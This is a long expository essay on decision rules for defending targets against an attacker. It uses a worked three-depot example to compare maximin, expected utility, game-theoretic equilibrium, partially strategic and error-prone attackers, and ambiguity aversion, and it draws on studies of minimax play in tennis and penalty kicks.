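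One answer is that bounding the set takes much less knowledge. To leave A unprotected, the defender of the depots needs to be confident only that the chance of an attacker getting through the fence is below one in three, whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million. The defender also doesn't need to forecast where the attacker will go, which would change in response to the defence. A judgement about fences, bombs or hijacked machines is more stable, because moving money from A to B does not help the attacker get through the fence. So the critic is right that the defender still needs probabilities, but they can be limited to what the attacker is able to do and need not cover what the attacker will choose.

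Excluding every state below a fixed probability is a bad way to use probabilities. Suppose a grid operator ignores any event with a yearly chance below one in 100,000, and each of the grid's 499,500 pairs of elements has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year. The operator would ignore every pair, although the chance that at least one pair fails that year is about 39 per cent if the pair failures are independent. The operator should instead limit the total probability of everything left out. Even then, a rare event that would destroy the grid deserves more attention than an equally rare one that would cut power to a village. An operator who sets the cut-off by harm as well as probability is already doing much of an expected-loss calculation.

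Dominitz and Manski propose a way to let states belong partly to the set without using probability. They give each state a degree of membership between 0, for impossible, and 1, for fully possible. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to one, so the decision-maker can raise one without changing the others. In the problem with a single guard, suppose an attack on A has membership m and the other attacks have membership 1. The decision-maker multiplies each loss by the membership of its state. The worst weighted loss is then 30 for guarding A and the larger of 60m and 10 for guarding B. The guard therefore goes to B if m is below one half, so a barely possible attack on A no longer determines the choice.

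This weighting can fail badly if the defender counts what survives instead of what is lost. The depots are worth 100 in total, so an attack on A leaves 100 if the guard is there and 40 if not. Multiplying by a small m makes both numbers small, and the maximin choice then depends only on them. With m at 0.1, the worst weighted results are 10 for guarding A and 4 for guarding B, so the low weight on an attack on A sends the guard there. With m at 0, every posting scores 0, so maximin can't choose between them.

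Dominitz and Manski prefer weighted minimax regret partly for this reason. They also report that raising a state's membership can lead weighted maximin away from the option that is best in that state. Their example uses negative scores, but with such scores it works only if the membership falls. A defender who measures outcomes only as losses avoids both faults. The more serious difficulty is deciding what a membership of 0.4 means, since no record of past attacks could show that it was wrong. Dominitz and Manski say it is an open question whether people will find the idea useful in practice, and they plan to study it.

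Dominitz and Manski also allow for a residual state, which covers whatever is missing from the list of named states. One of their examples is a study that modeled the US central bank from 1960 onwards as weighing three theories of the economy. The study gave a starting probability of 1 per cent to each of two theories that economists had not yet developed. Dominitz and Manski think it would have been more appropriate to treat these two theories as part of a residual state. The decision-maker cannot know what each option would lead to in that state, but may be able to say how much better or worse one option could be than another.

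For example, the defender of the three depots could keep 10 of the 40 units in cash for a threat nobody has thought of. The other 30 would all go to A, and the worst damage from a single hit would rise from 25 to 30. If the unnamed threat has a membership of 0.2, weighted minimax regret favours keeping the cash only if it could prevent at least 25 units of damage from that threat, because 0.2 × 25 equals the 5 the defender gives up at the depots.

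## Whether expected utility supports maximin against a real opponent

Suppose the defender has decided which attacks to count and faces a real attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible but cannot see where the guard is tonight. The maximin plan is to roll a die each night, with a two-in-three chance of sending the guard to A and a one-in-three chance of sending the guard to B. Even people who find maximin too pessimistic for floods tend to accept it here. Minimising expected loss may seem to lead to the same plan, but the connection is weaker than it appears.

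### Where the two rules agree

Suppose the defender expects the attacker's best plan, an attack on A with probability 1/3 and on B with probability 2/3. As before, the defender loses 20 on average by guarding A or B, and 40 by guarding C. Rolling the die also gives an expected loss of 20, so a defender with these beliefs can roll it and still minimise expected loss.

These probabilities are the least favourable prior, the probabilities over states that make the defender's best achievable expected result as bad as possible. If all three depots are equally likely to be hit, the best posting has an expected loss of 13.3. Under the forecast of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the lowest expected loss is 15, and no probabilities can raise it above 20.

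Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe the same agreement in statistical problems by imagining a zero-sum game in which nature picks the probabilities. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. If the game has one, the decision-maker's strategy is a minimax rule, nature's strategy is a least favourable prior, and the rule is a best reply to the prior. At the depots, the die and the attacker's best plan form such an equilibrium.

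Lim and Park warn that the least favourable prior need not be what the decision-maker believes. Unlike ordinary beliefs about the world, it depends on the options available. If the defender hires a second guard, the least favourable probabilities change from 1/3, 2/3 and 0 to 1/9, 2/9 and 2/3, so an attack on C goes from impossible to the most likely. A new guard should not change anyone's forecast of a flood in this way, but it might change an attacker's plans, since two guards would leave C open more often than any other depot. The least favourable prior is therefore more believable as a forecast of an opponent's choice than as a forecast of a flood.

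### Why the agreement does not select the die

Against the least favourable prior, always guarding A, always guarding B and any mixture of the two all have an expected loss of 20. Expected utility therefore allows the defender to use the die but gives no reason to prefer it to always guarding A.

A small change in the forecast also breaks the tie. If the defender thinks the chance of an attack on A is 34 per cent and the chance of one on B is 66 per cent, the expected loss is 19.8 from guarding A and 20.4 from guarding B. Rolling the die still gives an expected loss of 20, so the defender should keep the guard at A. A slightly different forecast would keep it permanently at B. The die's probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 make A and B equally attractive to the attacker, but this doesn't help a defender who takes the attacker's probabilities as given.

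One response, from Brandenburger and Aumann (1995), is to interpret a mixed strategy as the other player's belief about what a player will do, rather than as an instruction to randomize. On this reading, 2/3 is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the guard is at A, and the defender may have chosen where to post the guard without randomizing. Brandenburger and Aumann prove that if the players in a two-player game know the payoffs, know that they are both rational and know each other's estimates, those estimates form an equilibrium.

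Suppose the attacker thinks the guard is at A with probability 0.9 and otherwise at B. An attack on A would do 6 units of damage on average and an attack on B would do 27, so the attacker goes to B. A defender who knows this posts the guard at B. But an attacker who knows what the defender expects can work out that the guard is at B, which contradicts the attacker's belief that it is probably at A. The two sides avoid this kind of contradiction only if the attacker thinks the guard is at A with probability 2/3 and the defender thinks the attack will be on A with probability 1/3.

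The theorem still doesn't determine where the defender should put the guard, because both postings are best replies. It also requires each side to know the other's probabilities, which enemies rarely do. Aumann has described how the usual justification of equilibrium is circular, since each player's reason for playing their part is that they expect the other to do so. He calls this "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

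Circular reasoning about what each side believes matters less in zero-sum games, because the guarantee a defender gets by randomizing does not depend on the attacker's beliefs. But a defender who wants the lowest expected loss still has to assign probabilities to what the attacker will do.

### Choosing as if the opponent moves second

Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued for maximin by changing the game, as von Neumann had in his 1928 paper, so that the second player learns the first player's strategy before replying. The first player can then predict the reply to each strategy and pick the strategy with the best result.

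In this version of the depot game, the defender would choose the odds and the attacker would learn them, but not the result of tonight's roll. The defender would then lose more than 20 on average with any odds other than the die's, so only the die maximizes expected utility.

However, the defender may not be playing the version of the game in which they move first. Daniel Ellsberg attacked the argument in his 1956 article *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist*. He thought maximin suited only someone who had been forced into a fight and wanted to get out with as little loss as possible. Michael Bacharach agreed in 1987, in a passage that Brandl and Brandt quote. He accepted that maximin is rational for a player who really does move first, but wrote of that case that "convincing reasons for A [the first player] to assume that it obtains are missing".

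Ellsberg and Bacharach are right that a player cannot make the assumption true by finding it prudent, but sometimes it is true. An attacker who has watched the depots for months can estimate the odds well, and a defender who publishes the odds has in effect moved first. Airport police are in the same position when anyone can drive past their checkpoints. In these cases the defender needs no further argument for using the die. The objection is strongest when the attacker is a stranger who will attack once and has never seen the site.

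### A rational and well-informed opponent

A more careful argument leaves the order of moves alone and relies on what the defender believes about the attacker. It has three premises:

1. The attacker knows that going to A with probability 1/3 and to B with probability 2/3 does at least 20 units of damage on average, wherever the guard is.
2. The attacker knows how much damage the plan they actually follow will do on average.
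3. The attacker never follows a plan they know to be worse than another.

If the attacker's plan were going to cause an average loss of less than 20, the attacker would know this by the second premise and would switch plans by the other two. So the defender cannot expect to lose less than 20 on average, wherever they place the guard. Rolling the die keeps the average loss to at most 20, so no other plan can be better.

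The second premise requires the attacker to be right only about the plan they follow, and they can be wrong about the plans they reject. If the guard is always at A, the attacker might go to A one time in three and to B two times in three, do 20 units of damage on average, and never find out that going to B every time would have done 30. The conclusion is therefore only that the die is at least as good as anything else. A defender certain of losing exactly 20 on average with the guard always at A could leave it there.

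Even so, the attacker must know enough about the guard to predict the damage, and it would be convenient to do without that. Assuming only that both sides are rational, know this about each other, know that they know it, and so on, is too weak. As Brandl and Brandt explain, that assumption allows any option that survives the repeated removal of dominated options. At the depots it rules out an attack on C, which does less damage than the attacker's best mixture wherever the guard is, and then it rules out guarding C. It goes no further, because the defender can reason in a loop:

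- guarding A makes sense if the attacker will go to A
- going to A makes sense if the attacker thinks the guard is at B
- guarding B makes sense if the defender thinks the attacker will go to B
- going to B makes sense if the attacker thinks the guard is at A

The loop then starts again, though nobody has made a mistake. Brandl and Brandt report a 2008 result by Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze that fills part of the gap by adding a common prior, the assumption that the two sides' beliefs differ only because they have seen different evidence. Both sides should then expect the value of the game, here a loss of 20. A common prior is a strong assumption for two enemies who may never have met, and the result doesn't determine what the defender should do, only what the defender should expect.

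The three-premise argument also depends on the game being zero-sum. Suppose a rational attacker who knows the odds values A and B at 30 each and C at 10, while the defender's values are still 60, 30 and 10. If the defender rolls the die, the attacker expects to gain 10 at A, 20 at B and 10 at C, so they go to B and the defender loses 20 on average. If the defender instead guards A 51 per cent of the time and B the rest, the attacker still slightly prefers B, and the defender's average loss falls to 15.3. The attacker could hold that loss at 20 by going to A one time in three and to B otherwise, but has no reason to.

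If this attacker cannot learn the odds, the only equilibrium has the defender tossing a fair coin between A and B. The defender's expected loss there is 20, the same as with the die, but only the die guarantees this. With the coin, an attack on A would bring an average loss of 30. Yet an attacker who expected the die would always attack B, and the defender would then do better to keep the guard at B. Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed games of this kind in 1972, where the only equilibrium differs from the maximin strategies. The argument can also fail with more than two players, because there may be no single opponent trying to make the defender's result as bad as possible.

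### Putting a price on the game

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave axioms for expected utility and recommended playing maximin in zero-sum games, but the recommendation does not follow from the axioms. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994), in *A Neo2 Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, try to connect the two. They consider a person who ranks tables of outcomes, knowing that they will choose the row in each table but not the column. They ask what would make this person rank the tables by their maximin values, with mixed strategies allowed.

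Most of their axioms are familiar. The person can compare any two tables, and the comparisons are transitive and change without jumps. A table with better outcomes in every cell is at least as good. If the person prefers one table to another, they still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with the same sure outcome.

The new axiom has two parts. Replacing two columns with a weighted average of them never makes the person worse off, because the opponent has fewer options. Replacing two rows in the same way never makes the person better off, because the person has fewer options. Hart and colleagues describe this as tying the hands of one side or the other.

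In the depot example, the axioms limit the table's value in two steps. The first step replaces every column with an average that gives weight 1/3 to an attack on A and 2/3 to an attack on B. The defender then loses 20, 20 or 40 depending on the posting, so the new table is no better than a sure loss of 20. The second step is that the original table is no better than the new one, so it is also no better than a sure loss of 20.

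Replacing every row of the original table with an average that gives weight 2/3 to guarding A and 1/3 to guarding B produces a loss of 20, 20 or 10, depending on the attack. This new table is at least as good as a sure loss of 20, and the original table is at least as good as the new one. The defender must therefore consider the game exactly as bad as a sure loss of 20, and should pay an insurer up to 20 per attack to take over the risk.

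That is the value of the game, and it doesn't determine where the guard should go. Hart and colleagues acknowledge this: "we have not proved that 'rationality' implies playing maxmin strategies." A defender could agree that the game is worth a loss of 20 and still leave the guard at A every night, expecting the attacker to use the least favourable probabilities.

The half of the axiom about columns also assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute. A defender who thinks A and B are equally likely to be attacked expects to lose 15 by guarding A. After the columns are averaged, the best they can do is lose 20, so a supposedly harmless change raises their expected loss by 5. Hart and colleagues say that the axiom expresses an extreme aversion to uncertainty about the columns, as if an opponent had complete control of them. That is a fair description of how to value a fight with a capable enemy,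 but it won't persuade anyone who doubts they face one.

The claim about rows also depends on the players' interests being fully opposed. When they are not, a general may gain by burning a bridge, because an enemy who sees that the army cannot retreat may decide not to attack.

### Deriving the odds from consistency

Brandl and Brandt go further than a price and derive the strategy itself. They look at rules that recommend strategies to both players in every zero-sum game, and they impose three axioms:

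- **Consequentialism.** Identical options count as one. If the guard can stand at either of two gates at A with the same results, the total probability of guarding A should not change, and it should not matter how many equivalent roads lead to B.
- **Consistency.** If the rule recommends the same strategy to the defender in two games, and the same strategy to the attacker in both, it should go on recommending them when a coin toss will decide which game the players are in after they have chosen.
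- **Rationality.** The rule never tells a player to pick, for certain, an option that does worse than some other option whatever the opponent does.

A rule that satisfies all three axioms can provably recommend only maximin strategies. So a player who accepts the axioms, and thinks the opponent does too, has to play maximin.

Consequentialism is easy to accept, and it rules out the popular shortcut of treating every attack on a list as equally likely. A defender who uses this shortcut with the three depots on the list guards A. If a colleague then lists three gates at B as separate targets, all covered by one guard at B, the average loss becomes 20 for guarding A and 14 for guarding B. The defender therefore moves the guard to B, although only the list has changed.

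The proof starts with a bad recommendation and turns it into one that breaks the rationality axiom. Suppose there is no C, and a rule tells the defender always to guard A and the attacker always to go to B. The defender is guarding the wrong place, but this doesn't yet break the axiom, because guarding A would be right if the attacker went to A.

Now give the attacker five roads, four leading to B and one to A. By consequentialism the rule can still send the attacker down road 1, which leads to B, and the guard to A. Next, shuffle the other four roads, so that any one of them may be the road to A. The recommendations stay the same in each arrangement, since only the names of the roads have changed. By consistency, they also stay the same if a random draw picks the arrangement after both sides have chosen. Here are the average losses in that combined game:

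| Posting | Attacker takes road 1 | Attacker takes any other road |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 30 | 22.5 |
| Guard B | 0 | 15 |

Guarding B is now better whichever road the attacker takes, yet the rule still requires guarding A, which violates the rationality axiom. Brandl and Brandt use copies and shuffles to reduce every non-equilibrium pair of strategies to a case like this one. Only equilibrium strategies remain, and in a zero-sum game these are the maximin strategies.

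The argument relies mostly on consistency, which Brandl and Brandt think nobody had proposed before. The obvious defence of consistency would also justify wrong conclusions. It holds that a strategy which will be right whichever way the coin lands must be right before the coin lands. Suppose there are only two roads, one to A and one to B, and the attacker knows which is which. The defender should roll the die, and should still roll it if the roads were swapped and the attacker knew it.

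Now suppose a coin flip decides, after both sides have chosen, whether the roads are swapped. Each road then leads to A half the time, so whichever road the attacker takes, the defender loses 15 on average by guarding A and 30 by guarding B. The defender should always guard A, even though rolling the die was right for each result of the coin taken separately. The reason for rolling the die was that the attacker could choose which target to hit, and the coin removes that ability.

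Brandl and Brandt give an example with the same structure, and they word their consistency axiom to exclude such cases. The axiom applies only if the rule also gives the attacker the same advice in both games. In the example, the attacker should take the left road one time in three before the swap and two times in three after it, so the axiom does not apply. Brandl and Brandt show that without this restriction, no rule could satisfy all three axioms.

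The restricted axiom seems reasonable when the defender expects the attacker to reason by the same rule. If the attacker will use the same odds in both games, and the defender's plan is a best reply to those odds in both, then it is also a best reply when a coin flip decides which game is played, provided the attacker keeps to those odds. But to know whether the axiom applies, the defender has to know what the rule prescribes for the attacker, and Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that this is the perspective of an outside observer. A defender who thinks the attacker just likes depot A has no reason to take that perspective. The theorem is therefore the best available argument for playing maximin, but only against an opponent who reasons by the same rule.

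### Forming beliefs about the opponent

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, reject the search for a special rule. In their view, a player should form probabilities for what the opponent will do, as for anything else they don't know, and maximise expected utility. Whether the game is zero-sum then matters little, and less than whether the players will meet again, since in repeated play each can learn from what the opponent does and has to consider what the opponent is learning.

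Spohn takes the same position in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*. Other people's actions are parts of the state of the world, so once the player has probabilities for them, "the rational thing to do is, as always, to maximize expected utility".

Von Neumann and Morgenstern set aside the view of probability as a personal estimate, in a passage that opens the version of Kadane and Larkey's paper reprinted by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999). They wanted to use probability to build a numerical measure of utility, and preferred to define probability as long-run frequency. A single attack by an unknown enemy has no long-run frequency, so it is not surprising that they looked for a rule that did not need one.

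Harsanyi found maximin absurd for a traveller worried about plane crashes, but he took the opposite view when the uncertainty came from an opponent. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), he argues that Kadane and Larkey throw away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He adds that game theory can still help a player form sensible expectations when the opponent is not fully rational.

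This is good advice about where to get the probabilities, and Kadane and Larkey could take it without giving up their position. A defender who thinks the attacker is clever should give a low probability to foolish attacks. But as the loop of reasoning about A and B shows, rationality alone only rules out C, and the defender can still divide the probability between A and B in any way. To reach the value of the game, Harsanyi must also assume that the attacker knows something about the defender's plan, or that the two sides share a common prior. Whether either assumption holds for a particular attacker is a question of fact, and the defender may have evidence that neither does.

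Assigning probabilities to an opponent's choices also raises a more technical problem. Decision theorists usually define a person's probability for an event by the bets the person would accept on it, but Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, point out that a bet on an opponent's choice can change the choice. Suppose somebody offers the defender a bet that pays 60 if the attack falls on A. The payment would cancel the whole loss there, so an attacker who heard about the bet and wanted to hurt the defender would avoid A. The bet would therefore change the probability it was meant to measure, whereas a bet on a river flooding A would not affect how often it floods.

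Aumann and Dreze's solution uses only options the defender already has. The defender compares the available postings, and lotteries over them, with outcomes they could simply receive. Suppose the defender finds guarding A exactly as bad as a sure loss of 15, and guarding B as bad as a sure loss of 30. The only probabilities that fit are one half for an attack on A, one half for B and zero for C. Aumann and Dreze prove that such probabilities exist whenever the comparisons satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and the defender prefers any lottery that gives a better result whatever the attacker does.

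Aumann and Dreze concede that the comparisons are hard to observe, because forcing a player to choose between just two postings would also change the game. Still, their result removes the main technical objection to applying expected utility to an opponent. It does not restrict what the defender believes, so it supports using the die only if the defender's beliefs already favor it.

### Exploiting a predictable attacker

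The disagreement has practical consequences when the attacker has habits. Suppose the defender thinks the attacker chooses between A and B with equal probability. The defender then loses 15 on average by always guarding A and 20 by using the die. Kadane and Larkey would therefore always guard A. But if the attacker notices and attacks B, the defender loses 30.

Let k be the probability that the attacker finds out how the defender posts the guard and makes the best reply. Always guarding A gives an expected loss of 15(1 − k) + 30k, or 15 + 15k, which is less than the die's 20 only if k is below one third. Guarding A four nights in five lowers the expected loss against the predictable attacker to 18 but raises it to 24 against an informed one. For any plan between the die and a permanent guard at A, each unit saved against the predictable attacker adds two units of loss against the informed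 one. A compromise therefore never does better than both of those plans for a defender who minimises expected loss on these beliefs.

If k is above one third, the die is the only best plan. Expected utility can therefore select the exact maximin odds even if the defender thinks the attacker probably doesn't know them. The die and a fixed guard tied earlier because the attacker's probabilities were treated as fixed. The tie disappears once the defender allows that the attacker may respond to the odds.

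When there are many attacks, the defender can go back to using the die after the attacker catches on. Each attack before that saves the defender 5 on average, and each one afterwards adds 10 to the defender's losses until the defender notices. This may take a while, because two attacks in a row on B could be chance. An attacker who tosses a coin will produce them a quarter of the time. If the defender waits for five in a row, the delay adds 50 to the losses, and it takes ten attacks on the old pattern to make up for that.

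The attacker may also have created the pattern on purpose. As long as the defender rolls the die, attacks on A and B each do 20 units of damage on average, so the attacker can split attacks evenly without doing less damage. If the defender then decides that the attacker is predictable and leaves the guard at A, the attacker goes to B and does 30. A long record of even attacks against the die is therefore poor evidence of a habit. The defender would learn more from a pattern that reduces the damage the attacker does, such as repeated attacks on A during months when the guard stood there every night in plain view.

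## Choosing when the attacker may not be strategic

A defender who is dividing a budget can be as unsure about the attacker as a defender who is placing a single guard. With a budget of 40, the best split is (35, 5, 0) against a strategic attacker and (0, 30, 10) if the forecast of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 holds. Either split could be right, because an arsonist may have studied the depots for weeks or may choose B simply because they live near it.

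### How likely a strategic attacker has to be

Let t be the probability that the attacker is strategic. Otherwise the attacker ignores the defences and the forecast holds. A defender who minimises expected loss then chooses the split with the smallest value of

t × largest remaining damage + (1 − t) × average damage on the forecast.

When t is zero, the best split is (0, 30, 10), which leaves A open to damage of 60. To lower that figure, the defender has to take money from B or C. Moving a unit from C to A lowers the largest damage by 1 and raises the average damage under the forecast by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The move is worthwhile if t is greater than 0.1 × (1 − t), which is true when t is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The same calculation applies to each of the 10 units at C, so the defender should move them all to A once t passes 1/11.

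Taking a unit from B raises the average damage more, because B is the most likely target on the forecast. Moving it to A raises the average by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the move is worthwhile only if t is greater than 0.3 × (1 − t), that is, above 3/13, or about 23 per cent. Above that threshold, the defender should keep moving units from B to A until attacks on either would do the same damage, at (35, 5, 0).

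| Split | Largest damage | Average on the forecast | Best when t is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 30, 10) | 60 | 12 | below 1/11 |
| (10, 30, 0) | 50 | 13 | between 1/11 and 3/13 |
| (35, 5, 0) | 25 | 20.5 | above 3/13 |

So a defender who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a strategic attacker should use the full maximin split, even with no special aversion to bad outcomes. The defender doesn't need a precise estimate of t, because every value from 24 per cent to 100 per cent leads to the same split. The threshold is low because using the forecast split against a strategic attacker adds 35 to the loss, while using the maximin split against an attacker who follows the forecast adds only 8.5 on average.

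The probability t applies to the next attack. Suppose vandals who follow the forecast hit the depots once a year, and a strategic attacker strikes once every ten years. Then one attack in 11 is strategic, which is exactly the threshold at which C should lose its protection.

The thresholds also depend on the forecast. If a non-strategic attacker would certainly attack C, the defender can make C safe with 10 units and put the other 30 on A. The largest damage is then 30, which is 5 more than the best guarantee, so (35, 5, 0) is better only if t is above two-thirds.

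### The same calculation for American cities

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, minimise the same kind of weighted sum for 47 American urban areas. They value each city by its expected property loss and divide a federal grant budget of $675 million among the cities. Spending on a city lowers an attack's chance of success there, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The strategic attacker sees the spending and picks the city with the largest expected loss. In the main tests, the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to hit any of the *n* most valuable cities, where *n* varies from one to 47.

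In one case the non-strategic attacker picks New York or Chicago with equal probability, and every $100 million spent on a city cuts an attack's chance of success there by about 63 per cent. Here are three ways to divide the budget, with expected losses in millions of dollars:

| Plan | Attack on New York or Chicago | Worst attack anywhere | Average if t is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best if the attacker is not strategic | 7.5 | 57 | 32.3 |
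| Best if t is one half | 16.4 | 24.5 | 20.5 |
| Best if the attacker is strategic | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

The plan in the first row spends everything on New York and Chicago, so a strategic attacker attacks San Francisco. This plan has a lower average loss than the worst-case plan only if the probability that the attacker is non-strategic is above 0.73, the lowest such threshold in these tests. When Shan and Zhuang varied the budget from zero to $2 billion, the threshold was always above 0.58. They conclude that wrongly assuming an attacker is strategic is safer than wrongly assuming the attacker is not.

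The full worst-case plan becomes the best one only when t reaches roughly 60 per cent, a higher threshold than at the depots. To lower the worst case, the defender has to protect San Francisco, Washington and Los Angeles together, and a dollar shared among three cities lowers it by only a third as much. At even odds, the defender should therefore still give New York and Chicago some extra protection, although the worst-case plan's expected loss is only about 2 per cent higher than the best plan's.

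These tests favor the worst-case plan in one respect, because their non-strategic attacker goes to the most valuable cities, which a worst-case planner protects heavily anyway. If the list includes all 47 cities, the two plans are identical. Worst-case planning looks worse against an attacker with a fixed interest in a minor target, like the one who always goes to depot C, and Shan and Zhuang acknowledge that their threshold can fall below one half in extreme cases.

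Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information*, use a different kind of non-strategic attacker, who picks a target without considering its defences but then adjusts the effort to them. Their evidence that such attackers exist is that New York and Boston, where the attacks of September 2001 took place or began, were among the cities that received the most security funding between 2000 and 2008. This evidence is weak because most of that period came after the attacks, and the attacks may be why the cities got the money.

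They also ask what a defender would most like to find out, and conclude that knowing whether the attacker is strategic is worth more than knowing which target a non-strategic attacker prefers. At the depots, the answer depends on t. These are the reductions in expected loss from learning each fact before spending the money:

| Probability of a strategic attacker | Learning whether the attacker is strategic | Learning which depot a non-strategic attacker would hit |
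|---|---|---|
| 3/13 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| 1/2 | 4.25 | 0.75 |

Knowing which depot a non-strategic attacker favours would often change the defender's split when t is 3/13, but rarely when t is one half, because the defender is then already planning mainly for a strategic attacker.

### How strategic people are in practice

Few attackers leave enough evidence to measure how well they choose. Athletes do, because they make the same kind of choice many times against opponents who are trying to guess it. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), studied first serves in ten long professional tennis matches, most of them finals of major tournaments. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to anticipate which.

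If both players use their best mixed strategies, the server should win the same share of points in each direction, just as attacks on A and B do the same average damage when the defender rolls the die. If one direction won more often, the server could gain by using it more. Walker and Wooders divided each match into four games, according to who was serving and from which side of the court, which gave them 40 comparisons. They rejected equal winning rates at the 5 per cent level in only one, and would have expected about two rejections by chance alone. The one rejection was for Pete Sampras at the 1995 US Open, who won 61 per cent of points after serving left from one side of the court and 85 per cent after serving right.

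Each comparison involved few serves, though. At the 1980 US Open, John McEnroe won 59 per cent of points when serving in one direction and 75 per cent in the other, but with about 40 serves each way the difference was not statistically significant. Analyses of much larger tennis records have since found unequal winning rates even among the best players. Walker and Wooders themselves found that the players also departed from the theory by changing direction too often for their serves to be random. People often make the same mistake when asked to make up a random sequence.

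An attacker with this habit would be easier to guard against. Suppose the attacker has just hit A and is therefore only 20 per cent likely to go there next, instead of 33 per cent. If the defender secretly posts the single guard at B, the average loss in the next attack is 0.2 × 60 = 12, compared with 20 from rolling the die. But as with other patterns, the attacker may be faking the habit.

Penalty kicks in professional soccer fit the theory better. The kicker and the goalkeeper choose at nearly the same moment, and each kick is over at once. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that players had statistically the same chance of success whichever option they chose, and that their choices did not depend on earlier ones.

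Such skill may not carry over to an unfamiliar problem. One laboratory study had reported that soccer players also played almost exact minimax strategies in card games. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tried similar games with students, professional bridge players, poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker, and players from three American professional soccer teams. In one game, each side had two cards, and the minimax strategy was to play one of them two-thirds of the time. In the other, each side had four cards, and the strategy was to play one of them 40 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent each.

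All four groups were generally far from these proportions. The poker players did no better than the students, even when they knew they were facing a computer that would exploit their mistakes. In a later questionnaire, no soccer player said without prompting that the game was like taking penalties, and many saw little connection even when the researchers suggested it. Levitt and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that professionals could not transfer their skill from the field to the laboratory.

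A first-time attacker has had less practice than any of these professionals, so it would be unwise to assume that attackers randomise well. But these studies are little help in estimating t when the defences are in plain view. An attacker has to be unpredictable to beat a hidden guard, which people find hard, but one who can see how the budget is split only has to notice that depot A has no locks. For the budget problem, a defender would learn more about t from signs that somebody has been inspecting the depots.

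### Attackers who only lean towards better targets

The calculation with t allows just two kinds of attacker, one who never makes a mistake and one who never looks at the defences. Many real attackers are probably somewhere in between. Quantal response models them as more likely to choose better options, but not certain to. In the usual version, the probability of an attack on a depot is proportional to e^(λd), where d is the damage an attack would do there and λ measures how strongly damage influences the attacker's choice. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the attacker becomes more strategic. At λ = 0.05, the attacker is about twice as likely to hit a depot as one where an attack would do 14 fewer units of damage.

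Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, use this formula for two sites but mainly study mistakes by the defender. They prove that as the defender's λ rises, the probability of choosing the best split never falls, and they leave the effect of an error-prone attacker to future work. The depots are simple enough to calculate that effect directly. These are the average losses from three splits:

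| Attacker's λ | (35, 5, 0) | (24, 12, 4), in proportion to value | (0, 30, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 20.9 | 23.1 | 37.4 |
| 0.05 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 54.6 |
| 0.2 | 24.6 | 35.5 | 60 |
| Always the worst target | 25 | 36 | 60 |

The maximin split is the best one at every λ above zero. Any split that wastes nothing leaves 60 units of damage spread over the three depots, so a random attacker does 20 on average. An attacker who favours the depots where the damage is larger does more than 20 on average, unless all three are equal. The defender cannot make them equal, because C is worth only 10, but (25, 25, 10) comes closest. Mistakes of this kind therefore lower the defender's loss but give the defender no reason to move the money. The forecast attacker was different because he preferred B even after the defender had made it safe.

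This depends on protection working equally well everywhere. If locks are half as effective at A, the worst-case split of (40, 0, 0) loses 28.2 on average against an attacker who chooses nearly at random (λ = 0.01), while spending 20 units at A and 20 at B loses 27.1. So against such an attacker, it matters more to spend money where it removes the most damage.

Quantal response can also make extra protection harmful. If free locks made C completely safe, an attacker with a λ of 0.2 would hit C less often and A or B more often, raising the average loss from 24.6 to 24.9. Bier found a similar effect when the attacker and defender valued targets differently. Here they agree on the values, but protecting a minor target can still hurt the defender because it diverts attackers who would have chosen that target by mistake.

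### When the probability itself is unknown

All of this is easier if the defender knows t, but often the evidence does not settle it. One adviser may say 5 per cent and another 40, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Economists call this ambiguity, meaning uncertainty in which the evidence does not determine one probability for each state.

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives the best-known argument for treating ambiguity differently from ordinary risk. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred to draw from the first urn when offered $100 for a red ball, and still preferred it when offered $100 for a black ball. No probability of red in the second urn can explain both answers, because the first answer implies a probability below one half and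 the second implies one above.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Both bets in the second pair win if the ball is yellow, so the reversal violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that a choice between two options should not depend on states in which they give the same result.

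Ellsberg asked people informally, but many of them, including Savage, stood by their answers after thinking about the conflict. Experiments have generally confirmed the pattern for prizes. But a defender faces losses, and some experiments with losses have found that people more often prefer the ambiguous option. So the urn examples show that reasonable people can dislike ambiguity, but not that every defender does or should.

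In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits Ellsberg's choices. Like the rule that Brown and Cox recommend when the attacker's information is unknown, it takes the worst case over probabilities. The decision-maker considers a set of priors, which are the probability assignments that seem possible, and picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. The rule favours a bet on red, which has a one in three chance of winning, over a bet on black, which might have no chance. It also favours "black or yellow", which has a known chance of two in three, over "red or yellow", which could have a chance of only one in three. The rule is the same as expected utility when the set contains a single prior, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible prior.

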